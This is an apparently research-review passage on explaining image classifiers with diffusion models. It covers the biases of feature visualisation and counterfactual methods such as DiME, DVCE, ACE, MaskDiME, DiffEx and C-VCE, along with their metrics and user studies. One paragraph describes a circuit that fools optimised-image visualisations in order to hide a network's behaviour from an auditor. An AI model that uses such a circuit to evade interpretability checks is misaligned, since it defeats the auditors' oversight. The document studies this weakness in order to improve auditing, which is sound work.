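Görgün and colleagues point out that the main drawback of using a generator is not knowing which parts of an image come from the network under study and which come from the generator. If a neuron responds to sand, Stable Diffusion may add the sea and palm trees because its training photographs of sand often included them, even if the neuron responds to neither. *VITAL* avoids a generator by optimising an image's pixels until the activations it produces have a similar distribution to those of real photographs. The result depends on which photographs the researcher chose.

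The generator can also make a concept seem less important than it is. With the prompt "A picture of a howler monkey", none of Carnemolla and colleagues' 100 images activated the right class, perhaps because Stable Diffusion draws howler monkeys badly. "A picture of a puck" also scored zero, but adding ice hockey players raised the score to 79. The classifier may rely on the players, or Stable Diffusion may draw a recognisable puck only in a game scene. A concept that the generator can't draw at all will never appear, even if it would excite the neuron most.

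This ambiguity affects one of the main checks on DEXTER's reports. Carnemolla and colleagues added visual details from each report to the class name, which raised the average score from 64.7 to 81.1. Of the 30 classes, 20 improved, seven stayed the same and three got worse. In another check, they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the average hardly changed (76.8 compared with 75.4). Both checks suggest that the classifier influences the result, but both use Stable Diffusion throughout, so particular details could still come from that model's biases.

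For the palm trees in the sand example, a researcher could do the following:

- Generate images from the same starting noise and prompt without neuron guidance. If the palm trees are still there, the neuron did not cause them.
- Repeat the search with other starting noise and other generators, preferably from different families. Bohacek and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 neglect and overuse many of the same concepts, so their agreement counts for little.
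- Remove the palm trees from the image and measure the activation again.
- Compare the neuron's activation on real photographs of sand with and without palm trees.

The last check is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a generator. Augustin and colleagues ran a similar check after DiG-IN found images that a CLIP classifier mislabelled, including stone bridges labelled "steel arch bridge". They found real photographs with the same error, which the classifier made on 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts.

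Even an image unaffected by the generator's biases shows only what the neuron responds to most. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum of 10 on the same picture of a golden retriever, but one gives other dogs a 9 and the other gives them a 1. Their optimised images would be identical. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that, without strong assumptions about a network, the images that maximise and minimise a unit can't be used to reliably predict whether its response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They also built a circuit that made optimised images show arbitrary patterns, such as the Mona Lisa, while the classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone could use such a circuit to hide what a network does from an auditor who relied on optimised images. The circuit works by detecting synthetic images, so it might be harder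 to build one that works against realistic images from a diffusion model. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

*From Activation to Intervention* tests explanations of a vision encoder's features by how well they predict responses to new photographs. Its method changes one sparse feature inside the encoder and turns the altered activations into an image with a decoder trained for that purpose. The paper avoids diffusion because repeated denoising makes it less certain that the image faithfully shows the feature. A language model used the explanation to predict which of two photographs would activate the feature more. On bird photographs with the encoder DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time when given only the photographs that most activated the feature. Adding the generated images raised accuracy to 68.2%, while adding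 real photographs with low activation instead raised it to 73.0%. Using all three gave 74.8%. On ImageNet with the same encoder, adding the generated images to the most activating photographs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%.

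## Finding which concepts change a classifier's decision

A classifier may label a face "old" because of wrinkles, grey hair, glasses or the lighting. A counterfactual image is a version of a photograph changed just enough to alter the classifier's decision, so it can reveal which of these mattered for that particular photograph, unlike an image that just strongly activates the "old" output.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) gives three criteria for a counterfactual image. The classifier must assign it to the target class with high probability, it must look natural, and it should differ from the original only as much as the new class requires. An adversarial example, in which tiny pixel changes fool the classifier, can do well on simple measures of all three, but it explains nothing because nobody can see what changed. Most of the technical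 work on counterfactual images is about avoiding this outcome.

### Denoising a photograph towards another class

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the basic procedure with their method DiME:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to an intermediate step, 60 out of 200 in their experiments. This removes fine detail but keeps the pose and layout.
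2. Before each denoising step, compute a loss L. One part is small when the classifier chooses the target class, and the other parts penalise differences from the original photograph.
3. Draw the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ − Σ·∇L instead of μ. Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss.
4. If the finished image doesn't change the decision, give the classifier's part of the loss more weight and start again.

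Because an ordinary classifier can't handle heavy noise, DiME makes a fully denoised copy at every step and applies the classifier to that. Starting from step 60, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the diffusion model, in line with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report. They compared several sources for the gradient on a small set of faces:

| Image used for the gradient | Decisions changed (%) |
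| --- | --- |
| None, only noising and denoising | 8.6 |
| The noisy image | 19.7 |
| The original photograph | 70.0 |
| A fully denoised copy (DiME) | 97.9 |

The first row is a useful baseline. Noising and denoising a face changes some of the classifier's decisions even without classifier guidance, so those changes are weak evidence of which features the classifier uses.

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, applies the classifier to the running estimate of the clean image, which takes only one pass per step. It rescales the gradients of the classifier and the closeness penalty each to length 1, so the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers. With ordinary classifiers, however, the edits were barely visible, like those in adversarial examples.

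To make them visible, DVCE adds a second classifier that is robust, meaning that its training included adversarial examples. The gradients of robust classifiers tend to correspond to recognisable features. If the two gradients are more than 30 degrees apart, DVCE replaces them with a direction 30 degrees from the first:

direction = 0.87 · v + 0.50 · w

Here v is the gradient of the classifier under study, and w is the part of the robust classifier's gradient perpendicular to v, both scaled to length 1. A small enough step in this direction still raises the target probability. But if denoising removes most of v because it looks like noise, the visible change comes mainly from w, so the picture shows what the robust classifier responds to.

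*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) confirms that this can happen. Its method still produced meaningful-looking edits when the classifier under study was random and its gradients carried no information about the target class. The paper attributes these edits to the robust classifier. The same control is useful for any method that relies on a helper network.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoid a helper network by running an adversarial attack through a diffusion model. Their method, ACE, looks for the image x′ that minimises

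L_class(F(x′), target) + λ · d(x′, x)

where d is the distance from the original photograph x, and λ sets its weight. The filter F adds a little noise and removes it again in five denoising steps, so most noise-like patterns don't reach the classifier. A second stage finds the regions that changed most, regenerates them, and restores the original everywhere else.

The filter doesn't remove every fragile change. In a test on smiling, 99.8% of the images had the target label after the first stage, but this fell to 93.4% when the researchers passed them through a finer version of the denoising process. They had expected a drop because the attack had used the coarser version.

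### Measuring success

The flip rate is the percentage of images for which the decision changes. FID measures realism poorly here because most pixels come from the original photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore introduced sFID, which compares counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the photographs in the other half. For faces, they also measure the cosine similarity between a face recognition network's vectors for the original and the edited face.

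*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) collected results for many methods. The two tasks in the table are changing whether a face is smiling and turning horses into zebras or the reverse. ACE is the version that penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes, and RCSB restricts edits to a fixed region.

| Method | Smile, flip rate (%) | Smile, sFID | Smile, face similarity | Horse/zebra, flip rate (%) | Horse/zebra, sFID |
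| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiME | 97.2 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 0.0 | 243.2 |
| ACE | 97.6 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 47.0 | 122.7 |
| DVCE | not reported | not reported | not reported | 57.8 | 43.9 |
| RCSB | 99.8 | 4.79 | 0.91 | 94.7 | 16.2 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 99.7 | 39.7 |

Faces are the easier task, though DiME's complete failure on horses and zebras may be partly due to its settings. On higher-resolution faces, its flip rate rose from 41% with the default settings to 97% when Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened the guidance.

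MaskDiME is more than 30 times faster than DiME and about 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, the method from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023). It uses the running estimate of the clean image and allows changes only where the classifier's gradient is largest, starting from the top 5% of pixels for smiles and 10% for most other tasks. Without this restriction, the same guidance strength still changed every decision about smiling, but FID rose from 0.71 to 15.94. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) also restricts the edit, using a heat map of the regions that matter to the classifier, and needs no robust helper classifier.

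Another common measure counts how many face attributes change, with fewer changes considered better. Jeanneret and colleagues object that this rewards incomplete explanations. If a classifier relies on make-up to recognise smiles, a good counterfactual should change the make-up too. Their alternative, correlation difference, compares how often attributes change together in the counterfactuals with how often they occur together in the dataset's labels. But a classifier may ignore a correlation in its training data, such as one between make-up and smiling, and an explanation that correctly left the make-up unchanged would then score worse.

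People's judgements are less favourable than the flip rates. Twenty people rated DVCE images made with a robust classifier. They found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the images and considered 34.7% of the images realistic.

### A shortcut and a medical cue

Counterfactuals are most useful when they suggest something that can be tested without a generator. In ACE's edits for a celebrity-face classifier, Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that "smiling" often came with high cheekbones and red cheeks. They then photographed an unsmiling person with high cheekbones, and the classifier labelled the photograph "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. Other edits suggested that the classifier associates frowning with age, and its label for one person did change from "young" to "old" when they frowned. These tests confirm that the shortcuts exist, but a few photographs can't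 show how often they cause errors.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) applied DVCE to photographs of the retina. The classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Counterfactuals towards "diseased" added spots resembling small haemorrhages and other known lesions, while those towards "healthy" removed them. The blood vessels stayed mostly the same.

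Two studies with experts tested the images. In the first, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from a set of three. They were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In the second, five ophthalmologists judged whether the disease was present, and were right for 81% of real images and 78% of generated ones. The second study somewhat favours the method, because it used only generated images that more than five people had taken for real in the first.

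The lesions are therefore medically meaningful, but it is less certain that the ordinary classifier relies on all of them. With that classifier's gradients alone, the lesions added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. Clear lesions appeared only with the help of a robust classifier, which had a lower balanced accuracy (74.4% against 80.7%).

The number of lesions also depended on the closeness penalty. At a weight of 0.7, the method added only a few small lesions to healthy retinas, but it left traces of existing lesions in diseased ones. At 0.2, it removed those traces but also altered some blood vessels. What counts as the smallest sufficient change therefore depends partly on the weight the researcher chooses.

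### Ranking named attributes

A counterfactual explains one decision, and someone still has to describe what changed. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, start from named attributes instead. Their method, DiffEx, works as follows:

1. Show a vision-language model some images from the domain and ask for a hierarchy of attributes, such as "facial hair", then "beard", then "goatee".
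2. Use SDXL and the editing tool LEDITS++ to apply each top-level attribute to a set of sample images.
3. Average the classifier's scores on the edited images, and keep the attributes with the highest averages above a threshold.
4. Edit the images with the subtypes of those attributes, and keep a subtype only if it scores higher than its parent.
5. Repeat down the hierarchy and rank the results.

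This is a beam search, which saves time by following only the best branches. It can miss a subtype that has a strong effect if the parent concept has a weak one. If reading glasses make people look older and sunglasses make them look younger, "eyewear" may have almost no average effect, and the search won't reach either subtype.

A classifier of perceived age judged faces with a Balbo beard to be older than faces with a full beard. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect, but changing both made a face look clearly younger to the classifier. Adding a collar pushed a cat-and-dog classifier towards "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training images. Photographs of the same cats with and without collars would be a good test of whether the classifier relies on collars.

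In a user study, people matched edited bird images to the right attribute 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx, an earlier GAN-based method. The comparison is unfair because DiffEx's images came with the attribute's name and StylEx's did not. People's ratings of how well the edits kept everything else unchanged are more informative, and were only about 3.2 out of 5.

### A worked example with 100 faces

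Entangled edits can produce a convincing but wrong ranking. Suppose a researcher adds glasses to 100 faces, and the average score for "young" falls from 0.62 to 0.48. A separate attribute classifier counts what else changed:

| Attribute | Faces before | Faces after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasses | 0 | 96 |
| Grey hair | 12 | 31 |
| Beard | 20 | 21 |
| Smile | 48 | 47 |

Grey hair appeared on 19 more faces. Suppose the score fell by an average of 0.40 on those faces and 0.08 on the other 81. Together these account for the whole drop:

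(19 × 0.40 + 81 × 0.08) / 100 = 0.14

More than half of the drop in the score comes from the 19 faces that also turned grey. If passing the photographs through the editor with no requested change lowers the score by 0.02, only about 0.06 of the drop can be due to the glasses.

A larger sample wouldn't solve this. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across faces, the 95% confidence interval for the average drop is already 0.10 to 0.18. The researcher could restrict the edit to the area around the eyes, or add grey hair without glasses and measure its effect separately. Counting how many faces crossed the decision threshold would also help, because the average score can fall without many decisions changing.

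Averaging the size of each change and ignoring its direction, as StylEx does, also makes random damage look like a real effect. An edit that raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1 gets an influence of 0.1 instead of zero.

### Learning prompts for concepts that matter

Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2024), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, generate pictures of concepts instead of editing photographs. They build on TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as zebras. TCAV trains a linear probe to distinguish striped images from random ones. The probe's weight vector v serves as the direction for stripes, and the score is

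TCAV = share of zebra photographs for which v · ∇f > 0

where ∇f is the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the activations. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra output for 90% of the photographs.

TCAV normally needs a person to guess the concepts and collect the images. Taparia and colleagues automate this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work:

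1. A model that answers questions about images supplies 20 seed prompts for the class.
2. The program picks a prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from it.
3. The images are split at random into two groups, and TCAV scores each group.
4. If neither score exceeds a threshold such as 0.7, a LoRA adapter trains Stable Diffusion to prefer images like those in the higher-scoring group.
5. The program receives a reward based on the scores and picks again.

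For zebras and the classifier GoogLeNet, the main concepts came from the prompts "stripes", "running" and "mud". All 19 engineers in a user study expected stripes to matter, but most did not expect "running" to. The name "running" is misleading, since its images showed trees and matched the background of the zebra photographs. After training, images may no longer match their prompt, so they should be labelled again.

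The method also exposed a gender bias in a blond-hair classifier. The classifier gave female faces higher scores than male ones, and images generated from the prompt for male faces gradually turned into men with long blond hair.

TCAV counts only the sign of a concept's effect, so a concept that raises the output very slightly on every photograph still gets the top score of 1.0. In one comparison, every zebra concept from this method and three others scored exactly 1.0. Taparia and colleagues therefore also gradually removed the regions matching each concept from photographs, and this test ranked stripes first and mud last. Because training rewards high TCAV scores, an independent test like this is better evidence than the scores.

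### Naming the change with a concept bottleneck

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (July 2026) names the change in advance by placing a concept bottleneck in the middle of the U-Net. The method, C-VCE, adds noise to a photograph's latent, and the user switches a concept such as "smiling" on or off during denoising. A mask M marks the places where the gradient for the target concept is large. The noise prediction is

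ε = M · ε_concept + (1 − M) · (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_orig) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

Here ε_concept is the guided prediction with the concept changed, and x_orig is the original latent. The last fraction is the noise that would turn x_orig into x_t, so outside the mask, removing it leads back to x_orig.

On celebrity faces, C-VCE changed 97.9% of decisions about smiling, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on latents. C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4% of its images and 3.8% of the other method's.

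The two methods differed far more on the task of adding beards to women, where the flip rate was 74.8% for DVCE and 1.3% for C-VCE. The paper attributes the gap to the rarity of bearded women in the training data, which made C-VCE suppress the edit. This keeps the images plausible but hides how the classifier would respond to a bearded woman. A low flip rate may mean that the classifier ignores a concept or that the generator didn't draw it, so a separate attribute classifier should first confirm that the edit worked.

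Editing a named concept can also change other things in the image, because a bottleneck unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. The name adds little if the edited concept is the same one the classifier predicts. For a smile classifier, switching on "smiling" is less informative than switching on "make-up" and checking whether the answer changes.

### Missing concepts and unfamiliar images

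DiffEx can test only the attributes that its vision-language model lists, and C-VCE only those labeled in its training data. DiME and ACE follow the classifier's gradient, so they don't need a list of attributes and can be used to check one. If either method easily changes a decision that no combination of listed attributes can change, the list probably lacks an important concept.

The generator also has to model the classifier's domain well. DiME's face model failed to reproduce the exact shape of pendants and hands. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained their diffusion model on tens of thousands of retinal photographs, while DiffEx edited retinal images with the general-purpose SDXL. DiffEx's top ten attributes for retinas include "glaucoma" and "cataract", which are diagnoses rather than visible features, and its user studies covered only faces and birds. Taparia and colleagues warn that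 their method may produce non-medical images for a medical classifier if those images happen to activate it. As with images made for single neurons, some details can also come from the generator's biases rather than from what the classifier responds to.

Guo and colleagues point out that researchers generally have no correct counterfactuals to compare their results with. Researchers can create a known answer by training a classifier on data with a planted shortcut, such as images in which all the men smile and none of the women do. Jeanneret and colleagues consider this too extreme, because real attributes are only partly correlated and many overlap at once. A shortcut that holds for 80% of the training images would be a harder and more realistic test, as long as researchers first confirm on real photographs that the classifier learned it.
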